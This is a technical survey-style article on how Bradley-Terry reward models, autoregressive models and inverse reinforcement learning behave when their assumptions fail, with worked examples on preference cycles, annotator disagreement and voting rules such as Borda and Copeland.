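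If raters pay equal attention to every pair, their attention β only rescales the scores. A consistent liking for some formats is worse, because the fitted score becomes β times the quality plus a bonus for format. A Bradley-Terry model can fit such choices perfectly, so the model family is well-specified even though its scores don't measure quality alone. If attention varies from pair to pair, generally no set of scores fits the choices. Xing found a misfit of this kind, larger than sampling noise, in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. The misfit shows that the single-score constraint matters in real preference data, though differences in taste between voters could produce the same pattern.

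### Sequences that are easy to check but hard to predict

Predicting one token at a time can constrain which distributions a model represents, although any distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) showed in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that those probabilities can be intractable to compute even when the distribution is easy to describe.

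In their example, each string is a logical formula followed by a solution. A formula combines true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a solution is a list of values that makes it true. For the formula (A or not B or C) and (A or not D), one solution is 1101. A program can score any string quickly by checking whether the listed values make the formula true. It gives a string of length n a weight of (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹ if they do and zero otherwise.

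An autoregressive model must predict the first value of the solution right after the formula. Any formula F can be extended to "not N, or F", where N is a new variable placed before the others. The new formula always has solutions with N = 0, but it has one with N = 1 only if F has a solution. So the probability that the first value is 1 is positive exactly when F has a solution. A model with the right next-token probabilities would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which computer scientists widely believe has no efficient algorithm.

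Lin and colleagues conclude that no compact autoregressive model can match this distribution. "Compact" means that the number of parameters and the computing time grow at most polynomially with the length of the string. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which roughly means that satisfiability stays hard even for programs that can use a modest amount of precomputed advice for each input length. Under that assumption, a compact model cannot even approximate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, no matter how much data and computation are used during training.

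For strings up to a fixed length, a large enough model can store every answer in a lookup table, but the table grows exponentially with the length. A model can avoid needing such a large table by generating hidden tokens before the visible text. It could choose the values of the variables first and then write a formula that they satisfy, which is easy. This doesn't help when a user supplies the formula. Reasoning in writing before answering lets a model do more computation, but a polynomial amount of reasoning would still not be enough for the hardest formulas.

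Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a more familiar example, the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Someone writing such a sentence can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model completing the prompt has to factor the number.

Alignment training can create targets of this kind. Developers may sample answers from a model, discard those that fail an automatic check, and fine-tune the model on the rest. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) proves that, assuming P ≠ NP, for some models and some efficient checks, no efficient autoregressive model has the same distribution as the surviving answers.

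Banning a single word illustrates the difficulty. Suppose texts begin with X or Y equally often, and the banned word follows X 90% of the time but never follows Y. Only about 9% of the texts without the banned word begin with X. If the developer blocks the banned word whenever it would come next, half of the texts will still begin with X. To give the first token the right probability, the model must account for the chance that the banned word appears later. A model can easily learn this chance through fine-tuning here, but computing it in general requires a sum over all possible continuations. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) notes that this sum is intractable even for the probability that a text ends in "love". *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) finds that exact conditioning is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions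 of a logical formula, even when the constraint only fixes how a text of a given length ends.

These are worst-case results, and Lin and colleagues say they do not know whether most easily checked sets of strings have the same problem. Cao and Vempala also prove a result that favors next-token prediction, for recurrent networks and yes-or-no tests that examine the next k tokens after a prefix. If a test can distinguish the model's text from real text, reweighting the model's output according to that test lowers the KL divergence. So if a slightly larger network cannot reduce the loss by much, no small test can distinguish the model's text from real text. The network needs only polynomial size, but the bound on its running time grows exponentially with k, so the theorem does not contradict the hardness results. The theorem also assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss at each size.

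### The best fit and the trained network

The projection theorem of Pukdee and colleagues concerns the population loss, which averages over the whole distribution of comparisons. In the earlier example of a 70% preference for A over B, a score difference of 0.85 minimizes this loss. But if the dataset contains only one label for the pair, the recorded winner has won 100% of the time.

Now suppose each pair has one label and the network is flexible enough to score every recorded winner above its loser. Doubling all the scores then makes every label more likely. Repeated doubling brings the likelihood closer to 1, but no finite scores reach it. The likelihood therefore has no finite maximizer, and the fit depends on when training stops and how the developers regularize the network.

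If the score difference for a single pair starts at zero and follows the gradient, it eventually grows by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in training time. Developers could instead subtract from the log-likelihood a penalty of λ/2 times the squared difference. With λ = 0.1, the difference settles at about 1.6, which implies the winner is preferred 84% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it settles at about 3.4, or 97%. Neither is close to 70%, and the likelihood provides no basis for choosing between them.

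A real network does better than this because it shares parameters across pairs, so opposite labels on similar pairs pull its scores toward a compromise. It can therefore estimate a 70% preference without seeing the same pair twice. But which pairs count as similar depends on the architecture and the training procedure. A network that could fit every pair separately would lose the benefit of sharing, so unlimited flexibility would not make the theory hold.

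Training can also fail to find a good fit that the network can represent. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) trained a network with 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one symbol. They prove that such a network can represent this language almost perfectly for any vocabulary size. Yet with 131,072 symbols, the network did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each symbol appeared about 300 times.

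They attribute the problem to the output layer. During training, an error signal with V components has to pass back through a layer of width D. In the model families they measured, which included Llama 3 and Qwen 3, 95–99% of the signal's magnitude was lost. They then trained 2-billion-parameter models that differed only in output rank. The rank-4,096 model needed about a sixteenth of the training data to reach the rank-32 model's final loss. But a rank of 32 also limits what a model can represent, so the artificial language is better evidence that the problem lies in training itself.

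Dymetman calls these two problems the misspecification gap and the optimization gap. In his three-token example, he also trained models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. When the penalty was weak, the models collapsed onto a few sequences even if the family contained the target.

Some of the gap between a trained network and the optimum is random, because networks trained with different starting weights and data orders make different predictions. Izzo found that runs of the 70-million-parameter model differed more from one another, on average, than from the frequencies in the training text. Runs of larger models agreed more closely with one another than with those frequencies. Larger networks' predictions are therefore more reproducible but still differ systematically from the unrestricted optimum.

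## What does a reward model recover when human choices fit no single score?

Suppose judges prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. To match these rates, a Bradley-Terry model must score A above B, and B above C, by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A then scores about 1.69 above C, so the model predicts that judges prefer A to C 84% of the time. If they actually do so 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three rates, even though the majority preference in each pair agrees with the order A, B, C.

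### When a single score exists

Write ℓ(i, j) for the log-odds that judges choose i over j, so that ℓ(j, i) = −ℓ(i, j). Xing proves that scores reproducing every choice probability exist if and only if

ℓ(i₁, i₂) + ℓ(i₂, i₃) + … + ℓ(i_K, i₁) = 0

around every cycle of comparisons. In the example the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.10, or 0.60.

If a single set of scores fits the choices, the log-odds must sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons, because each log-odds is a difference of two scores and the differences cancel. This condition is also sufficient. When it holds, we can construct the scores by setting one response's score to zero and adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from it to each other response. Any two chains to the same response give the same score, because going out along one and back along the other forms a cycle, which sums to zero. The scores are unique up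 to an added constant, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

This condition requires more than a consistent ranking. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about judges that implies it. Each response has a fixed utility, each judge adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. If that difference follows a standard normal distribution instead, the choices fit a different model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, judges in Thurstone's model prefer each response to the next one down 84.1% of the time, and the best to the worst 97.7% of the time. The log-odds are 1.67, 1.67 and 3.76, so the cycle sum is −0.42, and Bradley-Terry cannot fit these choices exactly even though a single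 utility per response fully explains them.

A cycle needs at least three responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues note that alignment datasets typically compare each response only once, so the recorded pairs often contain no cycles, and a separate score for each response could fit any choice probabilities. Whether human choices fit a single score still matters for a network, because it gives similar responses similar scores and so has to fit judges' choices across many overlapping pairs.

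Pukdee and colleagues prove that developers can guarantee the condition by drawing the winner and the loser independently, given the prompt, from two distributions p₊ and p₋. The fitted score is then log(p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)). If a strong model writes all the winners and a weak model writes all the losers, a response that the strong model produces three times as often as the weak model does scores log 3, about 1.1. The fit is perfect, but the score measures how much more likely the strong model was to write the response, which may differ from how good the response is. The guarantee doesn't apply if developers create each winner by editing the loser, because the two responses then depend on each other.

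### The projection and its weights

When the cycle condition fails, training still converges. For a prompt x and a pair of responses y and y′, let w be the share of all comparisons spent on that pair, and let ω be the probability that judges prefer y. Written out in full, the projection theorem of Pukdee and colleagues is that, if no response is ever paired with itself,

expected Bradley-Terry loss = constant + Σ w × KL(ω || σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

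where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs, and each KL divergence compares two yes-or-no distributions. The proof collects the two ways a pair can appear in the data, with y as the winner or as the loser. If the model gives y a probability q of winning, the pair contributes

w × [−ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q)]

As in the general case, this equals the entropy of the judges' choice, which the scores cannot change, plus the KL divergence.

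Setting the derivative with respect to the score of response i to zero gives

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ωᵢⱼ] = 0

If a reward model can set each response's score independently, the maximum likelihood fit predicts each response's total number of wins exactly, even if it mispredicts individual pairs. When judges compare all pairs equally often, the fit therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

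How often each pair is compared can decide which response the reward model ranks first, even when the judges' preferences stay the same. Suppose judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. If judges instead compare A with B and B with C nine times as often as C with A, the model ranks A first and C last. It then predicts that A beats C 77% of the time, although A actually wins 30%. If A against B is the rare pair instead, B ranks first.

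Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with 16 items, using a small fixed network to define true scores between −1 and 1. One dataset followed Bradley-Terry. For the other, they chose triples of responses and shifted wins within each so that A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A more often than before. These shifts don't change any response's total wins or how often each pair appears. By the equation above, both datasets therefore have the same best-fitting scores, although no scores can reproduce the second dataset's probabilities.

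| Training comparisons | Score error, Bradley-Terry data | Score error, cyclic data | Probability error, Bradley-Terry data | Probability error, cyclic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

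The score error is the root-mean-square distance from the target scores. The probability error is the average error in the predicted choice probabilities, in percentage points. Both are averages over five runs.

The scores approached the same target in both settings, as the theorem predicts. The probability error stayed higher for the cyclic data, at 6.6 points compared with 2.8 when the model was correct, so some of the 6.6 points is ordinary estimation error. Most departures from Bradley-Terry would move the target, but Pukdee and colleagues chose a perturbation that could not, so the result does not show that misspecification generally leaves scores unharmed.

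A reward model also has to score pairs unlike those the judges saw. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well the training pairs cover the test pairs with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two candidate score functions, they divide the average squared disagreement on the training pairs by the same average on the test pairs. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio among the candidates. If it is low, two functions can nearly agree on the training pairs and still differ widely on the test pairs. Their error bound divides the misfit on the training pairs by the connectivity, so a small misfit in training can become a large error on the test pairs.

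The researchers computed connectivity for linear reward models trained on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. They tested all the models on general instruction-following comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, using labels from another reward model. The two datasets that focus on safety had connectivity of 0.00033 and 0.000085, and the models trained on them were right on 74% and 75% of the test pairs. A third dataset, SHP, had a connectivity of 0.0015 and reached 78%, even though its scores separated the responses less. Training on UltraFeedback itself gave 82%.

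### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

Xing gives an example in which the projection reverses a ranking. Responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 on careful reflection. The judges' log-odds are ε for A over B, 5ε for B over C and ε for A over C, where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.2, the judges prefer A to B 55% of the time, B to C 73% and A to C 55%, so the majority picks the better response in every pair.

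For small log-odds, σ(t) is approximately 1/2 + t/4, which makes the condition on total wins linear. Suppose that judges see the three pairs equally often, and fix the scores to sum to zero. For each response, the two fitted differences must then add up to the two observed log-odds, and this makes its score one third of their sum:

- A: (1 + 1)/3 = 2/3
- B: (−1 + 5)/3 = 4/3
- C: (−1 − 5)/3 = −2

all times ε. B ranks above A. Solving the equations exactly for ε = 0.2 gives the same order, with a prediction that B beats A 53% of the time. Xing finds that the order also holds at ε = 0.4.

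The log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5, but scores can only produce a sum of zero. With equal weights, the fit removes the excess by lowering each of the three log-odds by 5/3, which turns A's lead of 1 over B into a deficit of 2/3. With unequal weights, each pair's share of the correction is inversely proportional to its weight. If judges compared A and B twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would tie, and if they compared A and B even more often, A would come first.

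This example limits a common defense of Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward has the same best response. Here, the scores 2, 1 and 0 rank every pair correctly and belong to the model family. But maximum likelihood selects scores that don't give this ranking, because the loss depends on the probabilities, and B's big lead over C outweighs A's small lead over B. A correct ranking also isn't enough for KL-regularized reinforcement learning, which multiplies a response's probability by exp(r/β), so the sizes of the score differences matter as well as their signs.

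In Xing's account, uneven attention produces these log-odds. Each is the true difference in value multiplied by the attention judges pay to that pair, which is ε for A and B, 5ε for B and C, and ε/2 for A and C. For example, B and C could be two versions of the same program, so a bug in C stands out when judges see them side by side. If A solves the problem differently, comparing it with either of them takes more work.

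### Close or hidden?

Xing distinguishes between close comparisons, which are hard because the two responses are about equally good, and hidden ones, which are hard because judges miss an important difference. For example, two medical answers might read equally well while one recommends ten times the safe dose. If most judges don't check the dose, a Bradley-Terry model will give the two answers nearly the same score, just as it would for two harmless paraphrases. Xing argues that hidden differences are the greater danger for alignment because judges are likely to miss subtle misbehavior.

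Votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose judges choose A over B 62% of the time, which is log-odds of about 0.5. A could be better by 0.5, with judges paying full attention, or better by 5, with judges paying a tenth as much attention. Or B could be better by 1, but the judges have a habit that adds 1.5 in A's favor, such as preferring whichever answer comes first. Xing proves that some set of habits can reconcile any true ranking with any votes, so collecting more votes or using a bigger network cannot show which explanation is right.

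Measurements other than the choice itself, such as response time, might help. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people judged, in 31,854 trials, which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer. It carried only 0.0001 bits about how much closer that bar was, while the response time carried 0.035. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. It is unknown whether response time would work as well for judgments of text, because a judge who overlooks a wrong dose may take as long as one who faces a real tie.

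When judges consistently favor some formats, a majority can prefer the worse response, even though a Bradley-Terry model can fit their choices perfectly. Suppose response A has quality 2, response B has quality 1, and inattention halves the effect of quality on judges' choices. B uses bullet points, which add 1 to its log-odds against any response without them. A's score is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 and B's is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, so judges choose B 62% of the time. Because the bonus is part of B's own score, the log-odds around every cycle still sum to zero, and the KL divergence between the judges' choices and the best-fitting model is also zero. These choices would pass a test of the Bradley-Terry assumption, but a policy trained on the scores would learn to add bullet points at the expense of quality.

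### Rewards inferred from behavior

Researchers can also use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward from what people do, without asking them for comparisons. IRL requires a behavioral model, an assumption about how a person with a given reward would act. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the total future reward if the person takes that action and then acts optimally. With only two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with βQ as the score.

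Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe how an algorithm with a wrong model of human behavior infers the wrong values. For example, if someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm built on the assumption that people know everything relevant infers that this person wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting passwords might appear to enjoy resetting them.

In one simulation, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last one. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, because waiting only makes the reward slightly smaller. After Alice has waited six days, an algorithm that models her as rational apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to the task being worth less to her than the effort. When she does finish, its estimate returns roughly to where it began, because it now attributes all her behavior to noise. A second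 algorithm, which allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs much more weight than slightly later ones, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

An algorithm can predict actions well and still make such errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. An algorithm that infers that the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the actions correctly. Maximum likelihood can also favor this algorithm over one that infers the real goal. If the first algorithm gives boring work a probability of 0.99 every day, its total log loss is about 5.6 nats. If the second gives the correct action a probability of only 0.94 each day, it has a loss of 6.2 nats.

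*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various known biases and measured how well an algorithm could infer their rewards. Some biases made the reward easier to infer, provided that the algorithm accounted for them. Always assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference far more than differences between the biases did. In one case, a simulated person who could plan only four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a larger one was beyond that range. The algorithm inferred that the nearby reward could not be much smaller than the larger one.

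Incomplete records have a similar effect. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) note that clinicians' decisions can look poor when the data omit something the clinicians saw. They compute the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal, instead of assuming the clinicians made mistakes.

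### Which errors does inverse reinforcement learning tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove exactly which wrong behavioral models still give a useful reward, meaning one that has the same best policies as the true reward or, more strictly, ranks all policies in the same order. They assume unlimited data and require that the wrong model can reproduce the person's behavior perfectly. The KL divergence is then zero, as in the bullet-point example, so any error must come from inferring the reward from behavior.

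| Assumed model of the person | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the full ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the best action is always the most likely one | A wrong β |
| Maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

If a person picks the worse of two actions 10% of the time, however much is at stake, a Boltzmann model still recovers the best action in every situation. But the log-odds of the better action are always 2.2, so the model assigns the same reward difference to every choice. An algorithm that assumes optimal behavior cannot recover the full ranking even when the assumption is true, because many rewards share the same best policy.

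None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor γ, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. In what is called potential shaping, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole discounted path, the additions cancel except for one term that depends only on the starting state, so the person's behavior stays the same. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.98 cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by this shaping. But if the person's γ is 0.99, the additions no longer cancel, and −0.01Φ(s′) is left over on each move. If Φ is 1,000 at some state, the inferred reward can contain a penalty of 10 for entering it, for which the behavior gives no evidence.

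*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1. However close the two discount factors are, a distance below 0.5 is not guaranteed, because the shaping potential Φ can be arbitrarily large. At 0.5, the standardized rewards point 60 degrees apart. The same holds for small errors about where actions lead.

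Small errors in the observed behavior are worse still, because they leave no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward and the true one stays below 1. A person who takes tea 50.1% of the time and one who takes it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, yet fitting a Boltzmann model to each gives opposite preferences. This is partly because Skalse and Abate's distance measure ignores the scale of a reward, so reversing a very slight preference counts as much as reversing a strong one.

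Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more hopeful. Although they also constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the reward, they proved that under certain assumptions the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, and they supported this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that the proof requires a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists. Many of the results also require the likelihood to be strongly log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Hong and colleagues did not establish whether that is typical. Potential shaping creates directions in which the likelihood is flat, so the assumption excludes the ambiguity that the negative theorems depend on.

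*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bounds the error, assuming that a demonstrator behaves exactly as the model would predict for some reward close to the true one. The inferred reward is then about as good as that nearby reward. More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but not the remaining bias. This agrees with Skalse and Abate, who prove that for Boltzmann models the error stays below a given size exactly when the person acts as the model would under a reward within that distance of the true one. Whether people's mistakes look like the rational pursuit of slightly different goals is an open empirical question, though Alice's procrastination does not fit that description.

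One response is to learn how people deviate from rationality instead of assuming it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews the attempts. Chan and colleagues found that more accurate models of the person reduce the error in the reward. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an algorithm that learns the biases and the reward together from the same behavior, favoring simple explanations, always has degenerate solutions. For example, it can explain any behavior by assuming that the person wanted to do exactly that.

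Another response is to narrow the set of possible rewards. If only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so assuming the wrong one does no harm. This works only if the true reward has that form. Researchers can also collect different data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own β, because a person demonstrating the task may take care over some features and neglect others. The robot then asks for more demonstrations focused on the neglected features.

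## Whose preferences does a fitted reward follow when annotators disagree?

Annotators often disagree because they want different things, and the training data rarely record who made which choice. The data then show only what share of annotators prefer one response to another. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model turns these shares into one score per response, which settles the disagreement even if nobody decided how. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats the fit as a voting rule and tries to identify which rule it is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

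### Why the fit ranks responses by Borda count

A Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, their average probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative, under four assumptions:

- For each prompt, both responses in every pair are independent draws from the same distribution D.
- The reward model can give each response its own score.
- There are unlimited comparisons.
- Some finite set of scores minimizes the loss.

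Write P(y, z) for the share of annotators who prefer y to z, with P(y, y) = 1/2. Then

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) P(y, z)

As shown earlier, the best-fitting free scores predict each response's total wins exactly. Here each pair appears in proportion to D(y)D(z), and the common factor D(y) cancels, which leaves

Borda(y) = Σ_z D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z))

Let f(t) = Σ_z D(z) σ(t − r(z)). The same f applies to every response, and it increases with t because each term does. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this proof to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

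If developers collect extra comparisons for some pairs, the weights D(z) differ from one response to the next, so no single function f exists and the proof fails. The assumption of finite scores fails if one group of responses always beats all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this case by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. They prove that with this penalty the ranking still follows the Borda count when all pairs are equally common.

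### Mild majorities and strong minorities

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The others may need that information to afford college.

Suppose 60% of users value an answer about campus life at 5 and an answer about the grant at 4, while the other 40% value them at 1 and 9, respectively. The grant answer has the higher average utility, 6.0 against 3.4. But if all users choose the answer they value more, the campus answer wins 60% of the comparisons, and Bradley-Terry scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The comparisons would be the same if the minority valued the grant answer at 900.

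The Borda count ignores strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a response's Borda count equals its percentile in each annotator's ranking of the pool, averaged over annotators. Someone who slightly prefers the top response to the rest therefore adds as much to its count as someone who desperately needs it.

No other way of processing the same comparisons can always recover average utility. Suppose everyone values response A at 0. In one population, half of the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split evenly between A and B, so comparisons alone can't show which response has the higher average. The Borda order does generally match the order of average utility if people's utilities for each response vary around its average independently and with the same distribution.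 The grant example violates this condition because opinions vary more about one answer than about the other.

Random errors can also help. If each user in the grant example chose according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, the majority would pick the campus answer only 73% of the time, since they hardly care, and the minority would almost never pick it. The campus answer would then win 44% of comparisons, and the grant answer would rank first.

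Halpern and colleagues report bounds by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang on how much average utility the Borda winner can lose when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(η × the difference in utility). A larger η means that people choose more reliably. For large η, the best achievable average utility can exceed the Borda winner's by a factor of at least about η, but never by a factor of more than a constant times η². Even the best rule that uses one comparison per annotator can fall short of that optimum by a factor of about η/2.

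### A compromise or a bland answer?

With three or more responses, the Borda winner can differ from both the majority's favorite and the response with the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this example:

| Share of annotators | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
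| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest Borda count because it beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time. The fitted model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, but B actually beats A only 40% of the time.

This result is arguably a sensible compromise, because nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable responses over polarizing ones, which may suit a chatbot that gives everyone the same answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to strong preferences is also risky, because it caters to whoever has the most extreme ones.

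Critics see B as bland. Most people find it only slightly better than C, and its average utility is less than half of A's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should give the answer that most people rank first, if there is one. It recommends the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that on average does at least as well as any other distribution in head-to-head votes. Here the lottery would put all its probability on A. If the majority preferences form a cycle with equal margins, it gives each response equal probability. Bradley-Terry gives the three responses equal scores in that case, so reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would leave the reference policy's probabilities unchanged.

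Annotators can also gain by lying under Borda. Suppose the 60% who like A best falsely report that they prefer C to B. The Borda counts become 0.57 for A, 0.53 for C and 0.40 for B, so A wins.

The case for compromise is weaker when nobody chose the alternatives carefully. B wins because it does well against C, but C may be in the pool only because a language model happened to generate it.

### Adding near-duplicates

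Adding reworded responses to the pool can change the ranking even when no annotator's opinion changes. Suppose developers add two rewordings of B that annotators cannot tell from the original, so each version wins half of its comparisons with the others. B's Borda count falls to 0.56 and A's rises to 0.58, which puts A first. B's count falls because more of its comparisons are now with copies of itself and a smaller share are with weak opponents. If developers add a rewording of C instead, B's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.10.

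Adding a slightly worse rewording of one answer to the pool can reverse the ranking. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show this with five voters choosing colors, and it also happens in the grant example. Suppose the pool contains the campus answer, the grant answer and a clumsier version of the grant answer. Everyone prefers the original grant answer to the clumsy one, and 60% prefer the campus answer to both. The campus answer then has a Borda count of 0.57 and the original grant answer has 0.63, so the grant answer now ranks first. This ranking happens to match the order of average utility, but adding a clumsy version of the campus answer would have helped the campus answer in the same way.

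Language models produce many rewordings of their most likely answers, so the sampling weights depend on the model that generates the responses as well as on what developers choose to compare. To correct for this, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, represent responses as points in space and weight each one by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response. They then weight each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. In the example with three versions of B, each version would get about a third of B's original weight, and B would rank first again.

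They prove that with these weights and a small penalty on large scores, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the other scores. The proof assumes that choice probabilities change gradually across the space, so that people split about evenly between nearly identical responses. The clumsy grant answer breaks this assumption if it lies very close to the original, because everyone still prefers the original. Giving each version half the grant answer's weight leaves the original ahead of the campus answer, 0.575 to 0.55. The method also needs a distance measure that places responses with the same meaning close together.

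### Converting votes to majority labels

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers ask several annotators about each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Every P(y, z) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's average probability of winning becomes the fraction of its head-to-head majority votes that it wins. This changes the voting rule to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of these votes they win. In the table above, A wins two votes, B wins one and C wins none, so A ranks first.

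When majority labels contain no cycle, each response always beats all those below it, so no finite scores fit best. The fit therefore needs a penalty on large scores to produce the Copeland ranking. The labels must also match the majority of the whole population, and the majority among a few annotators may not. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a random panel of three sides with A 65% of the time, and a panel of five does so 68% of the time. In the example, B still ranks first with panels of three, but A ranks first with panels of five. With one annotator per pair, the majority label is just that annotator's vote, so the fit follows Borda.

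Copeland always ranks a response first if it beats every other response by majority vote, and the clumsy grant answer no longer affects the result. But a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one, so a minority with strong preferences has even less influence.

### When responses share parameters

Borda never ranks a response below one that everybody considers worse. If every annotator has a consistent ranking and prefers S to R, then in each ranking S beats R and every response that R beats. This guarantee requires that each response's score can be set independently, but a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters.

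*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the guarantee can fail for linear rewards. A linear reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the activations in a language model's last hidden layer, and training adjusts only the weights. The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a construction that shows how this happens. The version below uses rounder numbers. Each response has two features, helpfulness and harmlessness. Two thirds of the annotators care only about helpfulness and one third only about harmlessness, and they compare all six pairs of responses equally often.

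| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | −6 | 0.86 |
| Q | 3 | −4 | 0.55 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |

Everyone prefers S to R, yet S gets the lower score. The two groups disagree about every other pair, and fitting the majority's choices requires P to score moderately above Q, and Q moderately above R and S. With only two weights, the best fit is about −0.07 for helpfulness and −0.19 for harmlessness. S and R differ so little that correcting their order would barely reduce the loss on that pair, and it would worsen the fit on the others.

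The error in the table is tiny, and in this example it disappears if S is much better than R. The signs of the weights are more worrying, because with them the reward model would score a response with −10 on both features at about 2.6. That is higher than any response in the table, although every annotator would rank this response below R. A policy trained to maximize this reward could therefore become both less helpful and more harmful.

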